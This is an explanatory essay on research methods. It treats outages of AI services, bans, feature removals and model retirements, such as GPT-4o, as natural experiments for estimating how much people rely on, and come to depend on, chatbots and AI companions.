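# Service outages and abrupt product changes as natural experiments on AI dependence

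## Why an interruption can reveal dependence on an AI service

On the morning of Thursday 3 September 2026, three major AI chatbots failed at overlapping times. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the times. A routing error at OpenAI locked some users out of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex from about 7:43 a.m. Pacific Time. The company applied a fix at about 8:17, but a second period of errors followed. Anthropic's Claude returned errors on its website, in its coding tool and in the interface that other companies' software uses to access it. Anthropic later said the problem had ended by 9:16. Parts of Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, stopped working for about three and a half hours around the time of an outage at a computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Single failures are common, but it is unusual for all three services to go down at once, as Walker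 (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway*. None of the companies linked the incidents in the statements that eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* collected.

Researchers use outages, bans and abrupt product changes as natural experiments, in which something outside the control of both researchers and users changes some people's access to a service. They compare those people with others, or with themselves at an earlier time, to estimate how an AI service had affected their work, behaviour and wellbeing, and how much they had come to depend on it.

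### Who stands to lose access

Roughly half of US workers use AI for their jobs, though the exact share depends on how often someone must use it to count. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026), a report for the polling company Gallup, found that 52% of US workers used AI in their role in the second quarter of 2026, with 30% using it at least a few times a week and 15% daily. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 38,375 adults that summer, found that 45% of workers used AI for work at least monthly. The daily figure is probably the most relevant to studying an outage, since someone who uses a chatbot twice a year will hardly notice if it is down for a morning.

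The benefits workers report are even more concentrated. Lazer and colleagues found that 9% of workers say AI saves them eight or more hours a week, and that this group accounts for more than half of all the hours saved. If those reports are even roughly right, an outage could severely disrupt a few people's work while barely changing the average for the whole workforce. In Kemp's later Gallup report, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), frequent users say they now spend less time searching and writing, so those are sensible tasks in which to look for the effect first.

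Fewer people use chatbots for comfort than for search or work. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 10% ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship (*Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Younger adults were more likely to report using them for emotional support, at 20% of those under 30 compared with 2% of those aged 65 and over (*1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

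Other surveys report much higher numbers, apparently mostly because they count more kinds of use. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27% of internet-using US adults use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, which include entertainment as well as relationship advice and romantic chats. Newsday reports that the figure is almost 40% for adults under 50. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a national survey in which roughly three-quarters of teenagers had tried an AI companion (a chatbot used for friendship, romance or emotional support).

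### Why comparing users with non-users fails

A researcher cannot learn what AI does to people simply by comparing those who use it heavily with those who do not, because the difference between the groups mixes the effect of AI with everything that led some people to take it up. This selection problem would also arise in a study of how a ride-hailing app affects punctuality at work. People who take a car every morning may live farther from work, earn more, or have worse knees than people who walk or cycle. If the riders are late more often, the distance may explain it. If they are late less often, they may hold jobs in which lateness has more serious consequences.

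In workplace studies, selection tends to make AI look good. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, found that US employees who use AI are more likely to hold quality jobs already. If AI users then report more satisfaction or better pay, they may well have had the good job before they started using AI. The same doubt applies to the survey by Lazer and colleagues, where time savings rise steeply with education, income and seniority.

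With AI companions, selection probably works in the opposite direction. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,131 adult users of Character.AI, a site where people talk with invented characters. Users with smaller social networks were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using it, and those who named companionship reported lower wellbeing. These results could mean that the chatbot makes people lonelier, or that lonely people seek it out and would have been even worse off without it. The choice of usage measure also matters, because in the same sample more intensive chatbot use overall went with *higher* wellbeing.

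Following the same people over time helps somewhat. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. After adjusting for how people felt at the start, they found that sustained engagement went with lower wellbeing, and that less time with others in person accounted for most of the link. But they measured time with others in the second survey, along with wellbeing and current chatbot use, so the same pattern could appear whether the chatbot drew people away from friends or people lost touch with friends during the year and then turned to a chatbot.

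### Counterfactual, reliance and dependence

All these comparisons lack a good counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people over the same period without the event. If a commuter's ride-hailing app fails one morning, her counterfactual is the time she would have reached work had the app been running. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so every study has to approximate it.

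An interruption makes it easier to estimate what a user would have done if the service had worked. Suppose a commuter's app fails one morning. It did not fail because she lives far out or has bad knees, so her arrival times on other mornings are a fair guide to when she would have arrived with the app working. This comparison depends on why the service failed. A routing error, like the one at OpenAI, is plausibly unrelated to what users were doing that day. But if a service fails because unusually many people need it at once, that morning was already different from the others, which makes them a poor basis for comparison.

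This section distinguishes *reliance* from *dependence*, though people often use the words interchangeably. Reliance means using a service for a task, so that the task suffers when the service is unavailable. Dependence means that being without the service leaves someone worse off than if they had never started using it.

Suppose the commuter's car takes 15 minutes, and that before she installed the app she cycled to work in 25. When the app fails, she cycles again and arrives 10 minutes later than usual. She relied on the app, but she is no worse off than if she had never used it. Her neighbour had the same route and the same bicycle, but sold the bicycle once the app made it unnecessary, so he now walks for 50 minutes. The failure adds 35 minutes to his trip. Ten of those are the ordinary loss of a convenience, and the other 25 are dependence, because he would have avoided them if he had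 not taken up the app and given up his bicycle.

For AI, the equivalent of the bicycle is whatever people relied on before, such as a skill, a colleague they could ask or a friend they could call. From an interruption alone, we can measure only the full 10 or 35 minutes. To work out how much of that time is due to dependence, we also need to know what people could have done if they had never started using AI.

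### Why randomized trials do not settle the matter

A randomized trial solves the problem of selection among people who agree to take part. Because access to the service is assigned at random, the two groups differ only by chance, and any later gap larger than chance would produce is an effect of the service. However, heavy users increasingly decline to take part.

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran into this while trying to measure whether AI speeds up programmers. In its first experiment, which used data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval (roughly, the range of values consistent with the data) from 2% to 39%. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of them from the original study. The developers listed more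 than 800 tasks in advance, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, though the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

In February 2026 METR told readers not to put much weight on those figures. More developers than before had declined to join the study because they did not want to do half their work without AI. In surveys, 30% to 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks from it for the same reason. One described avoiding any task that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI.

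The resulting bias probably makes AI look less useful than it is. In a hypothetical trial, a coin decides each morning whether ten commuters ride or walk. Five live close by and save 5 minutes by riding, while five live far out and save 45, so the true average saving is 25 minutes. If the five who live far out refuse to join, the measured saving will be 5 minutes. That is right for the people who took part but far too low for commuters in general, even though the coin was fair. METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true speedup. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, losing them also lowers the estimate. Calling the estimate a lower bound is still a judgement, because other flaws, such as unreliable timekeeping by developers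 who ran several AI agents at once, have no obvious direction. METR expected refusals to take part to become a bigger problem as the tools improved.

The refusals are some evidence of reliance, because turning down paid work to keep a tool means giving up income, which praising it in a survey does not. But I would not give the refusals much weight or treat them as the finding.

METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which must have put some people off. One developer from the original study hesitated only because they liked using AI. A refusal also reflects the speedup a developer expects, which METR's earlier work had shown to be an unreliable guide to the actual speedup.

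Refusals to work without AI are even weaker evidence of dependence. One participant compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. This is a complaint about slowness, which a person could make without having lost any ability to do the work themselves.

Paying people to give up access altogether has the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* by Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), ten frequent users went four working days without chatbots, and one said she would not have joined if a coding assignment had been due. An outage also affects people who would have refused to take part in such a study, and the tasks they would have kept out of it, but the researcher cannot control who loses access, when, or for how long.

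### The events and the designs

Four kinds of event interrupt people's use of AI. In an outage, a service fails without warning for some or all of its users, usually for minutes or hours. In a ban, a government or institution blocks access, often for weeks and often in only one place. In a feature removal, the company keeps the service running but removes something people used it for, such as romantic role-play with an AI companion. In a model change, the company retires or replaces the underlying model, and users find that the same app behaves differently.

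Researchers mostly study these events with three designs. For a short outage, they compare the hours of the failure with the same hours on days when the service ran. For a ban, they can use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected group. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) applies this method to programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub during Italy's ban on ChatGPT. When a feature removal or model change reaches every user at once, there is no unaffected group, so researchers can use an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and compares it with what followed.

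The failures of 3 September 2026, when three services were down at the same time, would suit the comparison of hours. Someone locked out of ChatGPT alone can open Claude a minute later, so an outage at one company tends to understate what people would lose without any chatbot. The overlap left people with fewer alternatives, but it also made it harder to tell which of the three services they missed.

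## What a removal measures and what it does not

Users' distress when an AI service disappears does not show whether the service was good or bad for them. A coffee drinker who misses a morning cup may get a headache whether or not coffee has improved that person's life. People also suffer when they lose something or someone that was good for them, such as their glasses or a good friend.

### Three states and three effects

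Let Y(access, habit) be a person's outcome, here wellbeing on a 100-point scale. Access is 1 if the person can use the product now and 0 if not. Habit is 1 if the person has started using the product and grown used to having it, and 0 if they never did. The numbers below are invented, and each is an average for the same group of people under a different combination of access and habit.

| State | Notation | Wellbeing |
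|---|---|---|
| Never used the product | Y(0, 0) | 70 |
| Habitual user with access | Y(1, 1) | 68 |
| Habitual user just cut off | Y(0, 1) | 60 |

Subtracting one state from another gives three different effects:

- The removal effect is Y(0, 1) − Y(1, 1) = 60 − 68 = −8.
- The effect of having taken up the product is Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 68 − 70 = −2.
- The cost of the habit once access is gone is Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 60 − 70 = −10. This is dependence.

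The difference in wellbeing between having lost a product and never having used it equals the take-up effect plus the removal effect, here −10 = −2 + (−8). A removal study measures only the −8, so it can't determine the other two numbers. Suppose users of a different product also score 68 while they have it and 60 after losing it, but would have scored 55 if they had never tried it. An outage would produce the same data for both products, including the removal effect of −8. But taking up the second product raised wellbeing by 13 points, and people who lose it are still 5 points better off than if they had never used it, perhaps because it taught them something.

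The fourth state, Y(1, 0), describes someone who has just gained access and has no habit yet. If its value is 73, a short trial that gave the product to newcomers would find a gain of 3 points. A removal study would find a loss of 8. Both results would seem to favor the product, although the settled user is worse off than if they had never started. Experiments that introduce people to AI can measure its effects only on new adopters, which is one reason to study people who already use it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this by paying ChatGPT users to stop.

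Distress at losing a chatbot can grow without any matching benefit. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to make some versions warm and personal and others cold and formal, and assigned people to versions at random. Each week participants rated how sad they felt when conversations ended. Those with the warmer versions scored about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale, but their emotional health at the end of the month was no different, with an interval for the difference from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better. Their interest also faded, as the warm versions' lead in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points at the start to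 4 by the twentieth session.

The warm chatbots would have looked more valuable if judged by how sad people were to leave them. But a month of short, assigned conversations is milder than a devoted companion user's habit, and Kirk and colleagues could not rule out larger benefits or harms that take longer to appear.

### What would identify the other two effects

To estimate the take-up effect and the harm done by the habit, a researcher needs Y(0, 0), the wellbeing that current users would have had if they had never started. Comparing users with people who have never used the product brings back the selection problem, so it is better to recruit people who have not used it, give it to a random half of them, and wait long enough for a habit to form. This is getting harder as fewer people remain who have never used AI. A third of the participants in the study by Kirk and colleagues had already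 used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year.

A long follow-up is another way to estimate the take-up effect. If the habit wears off, a person who scores 60 just after the removal will gradually rise to 70, the same score as someone who never started. The removal effect will then have changed from −8 in the first week to +2, which is the take-up effect with its sign reversed.

This works only if the habit has no lasting effects. Suppose that heavy users let some friendships lapse, and that after the removal their wellbeing recovers only to 65. A researcher who took 65 for the never-used level would conclude that the product had raised wellbeing by 3 points, when it had really lowered it by 2. The permanent damage would make the product look better than it was. The follow-up also needs a comparison group, because much else can change in people's lives over several months.

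If users' wellbeing falls when a service goes down and recovers when it comes back, the fall is less likely to be a coincidence. But the recovery doesn't show whether the product benefits users or only ends their withdrawal, since either would make them feel better.

Caffeine researchers have long had this problem. In many of their experiments, regular coffee drinkers go without caffeine overnight, take some in the laboratory, and then perform better, but they may only be returning to normal. *The Caffeinated Brain Part 1*, a review of 63 studies of caffeine and brain activity, found that only 6 had examined this possibility directly. Researchers can test it by also giving caffeine to people who do not normally consume it. *Cognitive and mood improvements of caffeine in habitual consumers and habitual non-consumers* reports such a test. Reaction times and alertness improved in both groups,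 so relief from withdrawal cannot fully explain the improvements in that study.

People's behavior after access returns can be more informative than their relief. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations in the two-week group relative to the one-day group, while emotional state did not measurably change. Two weeks after access returned, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. If restoring access had simply returned people to the state Y(1, 1), the gap should have closed.

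The break may have weakened the habit, or people may have kept up the social contact they had gained. The two-week group said they were using AI less, but usage records from those who shared them showed no significant difference between the groups. Only 442 people answered the later survey, so the gap may also partly reflect who replied.

In the same experiment, loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but their daily minutes with AI made no difference. Account age may therefore be a better measure of habit than daily use, at least for loneliness.

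### Five explanations for a bad reaction

Users may react badly to a removal because they have lost a real benefit, are in withdrawal, are grieving for a particular companion, are angry at the company, or are inconvenienced. Several of these reasons can apply to one person at once, but they imply different patterns over time.

| Explanation | While access is missing | When access returns |
|---|---|---|
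| Loss of a real benefit | Outcome drops and stays down until the person finds a replacement | Returns to its old level |
| Withdrawal | Outcome drops, may worsen for a while, then recovers without any replacement | Quick relief if it returns early, little change if it returns late |
| Grief over a companion | Sharp drop at the loss or its announcement, then slow and uneven recovery; other chatbots help little | Recovers only if users accept the restored companion as the same one |
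| Anger at the company | Rises and falls with announcements and news | May outlast the restoration |
| Inconvenience | Appears when a particular task comes up, shrinks as people find workarounds | Ends, apart from a backlog of work |

Short outages mostly measure inconvenience and the immediate loss of a benefit, so they are badly suited to distinguishing these from withdrawal. Caffeine withdrawal symptoms peak 24 to 48 hours after the last dose, according to the *International society of sports nutrition position stand* on coffee. Nobody has established that giving up a chatbot follows a similar course, but if it did, a three-hour outage would end long before symptoms peaked.

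Workers who gave up chatbots for a study by Oh and colleagues reported considerable inconvenience. They put tasks off until the study was over, found ordinary web searches tiresome, and sent emails in less polished English. But they also felt that the work they finished was more their own, and a couple found other people more helpful than the chatbot had been. A study that recorded only their frustration would have missed these benefits of the removal.

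Grief is easiest to distinguish from inconvenience when a company removes one model or feature but keeps the service running. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and withdrew GPT-4o, users still had a capable chatbot in the same app, yet some described the change as losing a friend. Grief is harder to separate from anger. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the backlash, cites earlier work on the companion app Replika, whose users expressed both grief and betrayal after it removed erotic role-play. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), which analysed discussions in five online communities for AI companions, found that people experienced a loss differently depending on whom or what they held responsible and whether they thought it was final. Someone who expects a campaign to bring the companion back may not begin to grieve until the campaign fails.

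The widest evidence on timing comes from *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which tracked Reddit communities around 19 disruptions to AI companions. When a disruption began, the odds that software classified a post or comment as expressing anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds for stress rose by about 6%. The odds for stress then fell by roughly 0.4% a day relative to their earlier trend. At that rate the initial rise would take about 15 days to disappear, but the study followed each community for 14. The estimate is also uncertain enough to be consistent with no decline.

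A partial fade in the reactions is some evidence against users having permanently lost an irreplaceable benefit. It fits withdrawal, anger and grief about equally well, and it could also appear if the most upset users stopped posting. Lost convenience alone does not explain the reactions. Loneliness jumped more, with odds about 35% higher, after disruptions that took away something people used to maintain the relationship, such as the companion itself or romantic conversation, than after those that only made the product clumsier or less pleasant.

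### One person leaving and everyone leaving

So far Y has depended only on a person's own access and habit, but it can also depend on whether other people have access. One worker in the diary study by Oh and colleagues said that people who avoid chatbots are the only ones losing out. That feeling is reasonable when colleagues still have chatbots, but if the whole office loses access, nobody falls behind anyone else and the deadline may move. On the other hand, a worker who loses access alone can ask a colleague to run a query, but not if the colleague is locked out too. The loss to one person who loses access alone may therefore be larger or smaller than the loss per person when everyone does.

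The clearest measurements of this difference come from social media. A US law was due to ban TikTok on 19 January 2025, and nobody knew whether the Supreme Court would let the ban take effect. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) used this uncertainty in an experiment with 900 active US TikTok users aged 18 to 27, recruited between 6 and 9 January, just before the court's hearing. On average, participants thought there was a 46% chance that the ban would begin on schedule.

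The researchers randomly assigned each participant one *other* app: Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat. They then asked for the lowest payment the participant would accept to deactivate that app for four weeks in each of three situations:

- TikTok stays available to everyone.
- TikTok stays available, but the participant alone gives it up in return for a separate payment.
- The ban removes TikTok for everyone in the United States.

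One in ten participants could have their answer carried out, for whichever situation occurred. The researchers would draw a random price and, if it was above the participant's stated minimum, offer that amount for deactivating the app. The stated minimum affected whether the deal went ahead but not the price, so participants had no reason to exaggerate.

People's exact prices are noisy, so the main result is the percentage of participants who valued the app more in one situation than in another, minus the percentage who valued it less.

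| App | Leaving TikTok alone, compared with no ban | Ban for everyone, compared with no ban | Ban for everyone, compared with leaving alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | +13.9 points | +48.1 points | +25.0 points |
| YouTube | +24.4 points | +41.8 points | +16.0 points |
| Snapchat | −0.7 points | +14.8 points | +15.5 points |

On average, Snapchat did not replace TikTok for people who left TikTok on their own, but it did if everybody left. This is probably because people use Snapchat mainly to message friends, so it becomes more useful when those friends move there from TikTok. In a follow-up survey of 601 TikTok users in March 2026, 59% of those asked about Snapchat ranked friends switching to it as the most important change after a ban. For YouTube, 61% chose the arrival of video creators.

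These prices are for giving up the alternatives, so they show how much more people would value a replacement, not how much they would miss TikTok. They are also forecasts, because TikTok went down for only about 14 hours and nobody could observe how people would have valued the other apps after a month without TikTok. Of the 55 participants the researchers selected to deactivate an app, 60% agreed.

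Another experiment found that the price students put on losing TikTok itself depended on who else was leaving. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which offered US college students real money in a similar way. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on the same research, gives the amounts. Students who used TikTok needed an average of $55 to leave it for four weeks while everyone else stayed, and $39 if the researchers were also asking other participants at their university to leave. But they would pay $24 to have all the participants, themselves included, leave together. For Instagram, the corresponding figures were $47, $37 and a payment of $6.

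The students' answers are consistent. A student who leaves TikTok while friends stay misses what they are talking about, but misses less if they leave too. This complicates the never-used state in the model, because never having used TikTok on a campus full of TikTok users is different from living on a campus without it. A study that removes one person at a time can measure only the first.

How far this carries over to AI depends on the use. Private conversations with an AI companion don't obviously depend on a network of friends, so losing the companion alone may feel much like losing it when everyone else does, except that in the second case other people online are grieving too. At work the difference could be large. An outage at a major provider is closer to everyone leaving, while an experiment that pays scattered volunteers to stop using AI measures the effect of leaving alone, so the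 two can give different results and both be right.

### When the removal is meant to protect people

Companies often remove a product or feature because they believe it is harmful. Of the 30 companion disruptions that Do and colleagues catalogued, 15 happened for safety or regulatory reasons. In one of these, Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chat in late 2025, following legal and regulatory pressure after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. Some of those who lost access found it very distressing.

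One view is that this kind of distress is acceptable if it ends a harm. That could be true in the invented example if users' scores fall from 68 to 60 when the product is removed, then rise by a point a week until they reach 70. Users would be below their old level for eight weeks. Their total gains would match their total losses after 25 weeks and exceed them from then on, but a study that stopped after two weeks would record only the losses.

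The opposing view is that the distress is itself the harm. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions (2025)* treats exposure to abrupt discontinuation as a harmful trait because losing a companion can cause grief, depression, anxiety and feelings of abandonment. The comparison is with a companion whose maker had planned for its end and whose users knew it might come. By that standard, a sudden removal can be harmful even if users are eventually better off without the product.

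Much of the disagreement over a removal is about what to compare it with. Defenders compare it with leaving the product in place, and critics compare it with a gentler ending. Both can be right, in which case the company should remove the product, but more carefully. The two positions conflict when the danger is urgent, because giving users notice prolongs their exposure.

Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. Do and colleagues estimated that the odds of a post expressing suicidal thoughts rose by about 11% when a disruption began, although the range of plausible values included no change. If a disruption seriously harms even a few people, a later gain of two points for everyone else does not cancel that harm. The same reasoning applies to people harmed when a dangerous product is left running.

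The removal took users from 68 to 60, but they would have been at 70 if the company had never sold them the product. A company that creates a habit and then breaks it is responsible for the full 10-point difference, even if removing the product was the right decision.

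## Choosing an event and fixing its date

To estimate a removal effect, a researcher needs an event that took a service away from people for reasons unconnected with them. A candidate should pass five tests:

- Users did not choose it, as they do when they cancel a subscription.
- Its cause has nothing to do with the outcome. A chatbot that fails because a cable broke passes this test, but one that fails because exam week doubled its traffic does not.
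- The researcher knows when it began and ended. An error of half an hour hardly matters for a month-long ban but can ruin a study of a one-hour outage.
- It really cut use. If most people never noticed the event, there was no removal to study.
- Nothing else that could move the outcome changed at the same time.

Most real events fail at least one of these. Such an event can still be useful if the researcher can work out in which direction the failure biases the estimate.

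Researchers studying outages can start with *LLM Service Outages and Incident Reports* (2024), a public collection of the records that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI had posted for eight services up to the end of August 2024. For later outages, they can check the companies' status pages, which sometimes explain the cause of a failure.

### Why the cause of an outage matters

ChatGPT failed for many users on Wednesday 19 February 2025, from 9:48 to 11:19 a.m. Pacific Time. According to OpenAI's *Elevated errors for ChatGPT* (2025), a misconfigured internal experiment set off a surge in traffic that used up the available computing capacity. This account makes the outage usable as a natural experiment, because the surge came from OpenAI's mistake and not from anything users needed that morning. A researcher who knew only that heavy traffic had caused the outage would probably reject it.

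If users had caused the surge, the study could have got even the sign of the effect wrong. Suppose students with a working chatbot write 400 words an hour on an ordinary evening and would write 700 on the night before a deadline. So many log in that night that the chatbot fails, and they write 550. The outage reduced their output by 150 words an hour, but a researcher who compares that night with an ordinary one will find that they wrote 150 more, and may conclude that they work better without AI.

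With AI companions, the error would probably go in the opposite direction. If frightening news sends so many people to their companions that the service fails, they would have been anxious that evening even without the outage, but the study will attribute all of their anxiety to it.

An outage can also start for one reason and continue for another. OpenAI's *Increased errors for ChatGPT* describes a failure that began at 3:30 a.m., when a database run by a supplier broke down. The supplier restored it by 4:25, but errors continued until 7:08 because web servers kept restarting. OpenAI believed at the time that users retrying their requests had overloaded the servers. The start of that outage passes the test of cause, but its length may not, since people retry more when they badly need an answer. Longer outages therefore should not be treated as larger doses of the same treatment. A researcher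 could still use the event by comparing a fixed period, say 3:30 to 7:30, with the same hours on other days.

Recovery can be interrupted too. On 23 July 2026, a supplier's failed network maintenance disrupted ChatGPT and other services from 7:44 a.m. (OpenAI, 2026). Service recovered at 11:16, but the supplier's automatic defences against malicious traffic then caused a second wave of failures that lasted until about 2:26 p.m. Users do not appear to have caused either wave. But if they caught up on work between the two, the event would look less disruptive than an unbroken outage of the same length.

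### Comparing users within one outage

On 19 February 2025, OpenAI temporarily cut off free ChatGPT users to stabilize the system. Service for paid users then recovered gradually as capacity returned. For part of the morning, some people had access and others did not, so researchers can compare them within a single event. This comparison cancels out anything that affected everyone that morning, such as a big news story.

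Free and paid users differ in many ways, so the researcher should compare how much each group changed from its own ordinary mornings. This comparison works only if both groups lose about the same amount of work per hour without the service, and people who pay for a chatbot probably lose more. Suppose free users were without service for 90 minutes and paid users for 45, and that for every 45 minutes without it, a free user finishes one task fewer and a paid user two fewer. Both groups would finish two fewer tasks than usual, so the comparison would show no difference even though the outage hurt both. The comparison also requires the company's logs, because OpenAI did not publish when it cut off free users or how quickly the paid ones came back.

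A failure in one region avoids part of this difficulty, since people choose their subscription but not the data centre that handles their requests. On 19 July 2026, maintenance reduced capacity in one region, and some ChatGPT users could not load or continue conversations for about an hour, according to OpenAI (2026). Users whose requests went elsewhere are a more natural comparison group than users on another plan. Because 19 July was a Sunday, this outage is less useful for studying work. The failure four days later also began in one region, and it covered most of a working day.

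### Whether the recorded times are right and use really fell

Companies often learn of a failure after their users do. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. False alarms were also more common, at 11.0% compared with 3.8%. Almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so monitoring may have improved since. Even so, it is safer to treat the time at which a company opens an incident as the latest plausible start of the failure, not the actual start.

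Sources can give different start and end times for the same outage, as they did for ChatGPT's failure on 3 September 2026. Xinhua, citing OpenAI, reported that the routing error lasted from about 14:43 to 15:17 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), Pulsetic's copy of OpenAI's status messages, lists the incident as lasting from 14:58 to 16:55. A researcher who used 14:58 as the start would count 15 of the routing error's 34 minutes as normal service. Using 16:55 as the end might include a long period when most people could work, although that time may also reflect a second period of errors that day. Some effects may have lasted even longer, since OpenAI warned that some people who controlled Codex remotely might have to pair their phones again.

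Failed requests in the company's logs would show the timing and size of the drop. Outsiders who can't get those logs may turn to firms such as Similarweb and Semrush, which sell estimates of website traffic. In *Do Third-Party Web Traffic Estimates Preserve Causal Variation?*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) checked whether such estimates reflect known outages. They plotted Similarweb's daily estimates of visits that Google and Bing sent to 7,791 popular websites around a Google disruption on 1 May 2024 and a Bing outage of several hours on 23 May. The estimates showed no clear change on the day of either event.

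Short failures may barely dent a full day's count even in perfect data, so the missing dips do not prove that the estimates are at fault. But the authors show how they could be. These firms combine partial data with predictions, and a model that expects traffic to be stable may treat a sudden drop as an error. In a simplified version,

reported traffic = (1 − λ) × true traffic + λ × predicted traffic,

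where λ is the weight on the prediction. If an outage cuts visits from 100 to 60, the prediction stays at 100 and λ is 0.75, the reported figure is 90. A fall of 40% has become a fall of 10%.

The estimates are even worse for finding out where users went, because the firm may base its figure for one site partly on data from similar sites. Suppose visits to the main chatbot fall by 40 and visits to a rival rise by 10. The firm estimates the rival's change by averaging the true change with a prediction equal to half the main chatbot's change. It would report a change of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.5 × −40) = −5 for the rival, so users who switched would seem to have left both services.

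For lasting changes, smoothing can make an abrupt drop look gradual, because the predictions take time to catch up. If the firm later revises its past estimates, part of the drop may appear before the event, and a researcher could mistake it for users preparing to leave. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan advise against using these estimates for any causal question. That seems right for outages, where the whole study depends on a few hours.

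### Six kinds of change to AI companions

Users can also lose a service through deliberate changes. For AI companions, the widest list of such changes comes from Do and colleagues, who searched for news and announcements about 79 widely downloaded apps and separately searched for services that had shut down. Their 30 disruptions, on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, fall into six types. The last column below is a judgement about what each type is best suited to studying.

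| Type of disruption | Events | Example | Suited to testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of a service, character or model | 11 | The app Soulmate shuts down | What users lose when the companion goes altogether |
| Limits on the amount or permanence of interaction | 7 | Chai shows only the last 14 days of chat history | Whether less use, or less shared history, changes the outcome |
| Limits on what users can say or do | 5 | ChatGPT sends sensitive conversations to other models | How much one kind of conversation matters |
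| Change of underlying model | 4 | Character.AI introduces its PipSqueak 2 model | Whether users are attached to a particular personality |
| Loss of one way to reach the service | 2 | SpicyChat disappears from Apple's app store | Inconvenience, since the companion itself survives |
| Removal of a feature | 1 | Replika removes erotic role-play | What one feature contributed while the rest stayed |

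Losing an access channel could serve as a rough placebo test for the other types of event. If SpicyChat users, who could still reach the same companions on the web, reacted as badly as people who had lost theirs completely, the reaction probably reflected anger or inconvenience more than grief.

The researchers also recorded why each change happened. Besides the 15 events with safety or regulatory reasons, 11 had commercial or organizational reasons and 5 came from ordinary product development, with one event counted in two categories. The reason matters when testing whether a change affected users. A company that restricts a companion because users are coming to harm is responding to the same outcome a study would measure. If distress was already rising, it might have kept rising without the restriction, and anyone making a simple comparison would attribute the increase to the restriction.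 By contrast, when Embodied, the maker of the children's robot Moxie, closed after a funding round collapsed, the timing depended on investors.

A researcher still has to read the history of each event, because the category alone does not settle the question. Do and colleagues count rules imposed by third parties as regulatory reasons, so these 15 events include Character.AI's removal of characters over copyright claims. Copyright holders are unlikely to have timed their claims by users' mood.

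An event can do well on one test and badly on another. None of the five limits on what users could say or do came with adequate notice, so users had little chance to react early, but all five had safety or regulatory reasons. Of the 11 withdrawals, 5 came with adequate notice, which helps users but makes the events harder to study.

A more serious weakness is how Do and colleagues selected events. They included a change only if users completely lost access to the companion or there was a documented negative reaction. This kept out trivial updates, but it also selected events partly by their outcome. If ten companies change their models and users protest at two of the changes, a study of those two will greatly overstate the effect of a typical model change. Do and colleagues acknowledge that their list may overrepresent controversial events. The list is therefore useful for finding cases to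 study, but not for estimating the average effect of changing an AI companion.

### The several dates of GPT-4o's removal

Product changes rarely have a single date. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and soon restored it for paying users. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). The removal, restoration, announcement and retirement could each serve as the event, but each has a different flaw.

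In August, users lost GPT-4o and gained GPT-5 at the same time, so any change in outcomes mixes the two effects. OpenAI then restored GPT-4o to paying users only, which allows a comparison with users who did not get it back. But it did so after some of those paying users said they needed more time and preferred the model's warmth. Their unhappiness helped cause the restoration, and it might have faded anyway. On 29 January, users still had the model and lost only the expectation of keeping it.

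Users had 15 days to prepare before OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February. The company also retired GPT-4.1, two smaller models and the original versions of GPT-5 that day. The next day was Valentine's Day, when some people who use a chatbot for romance might feel low in any year.

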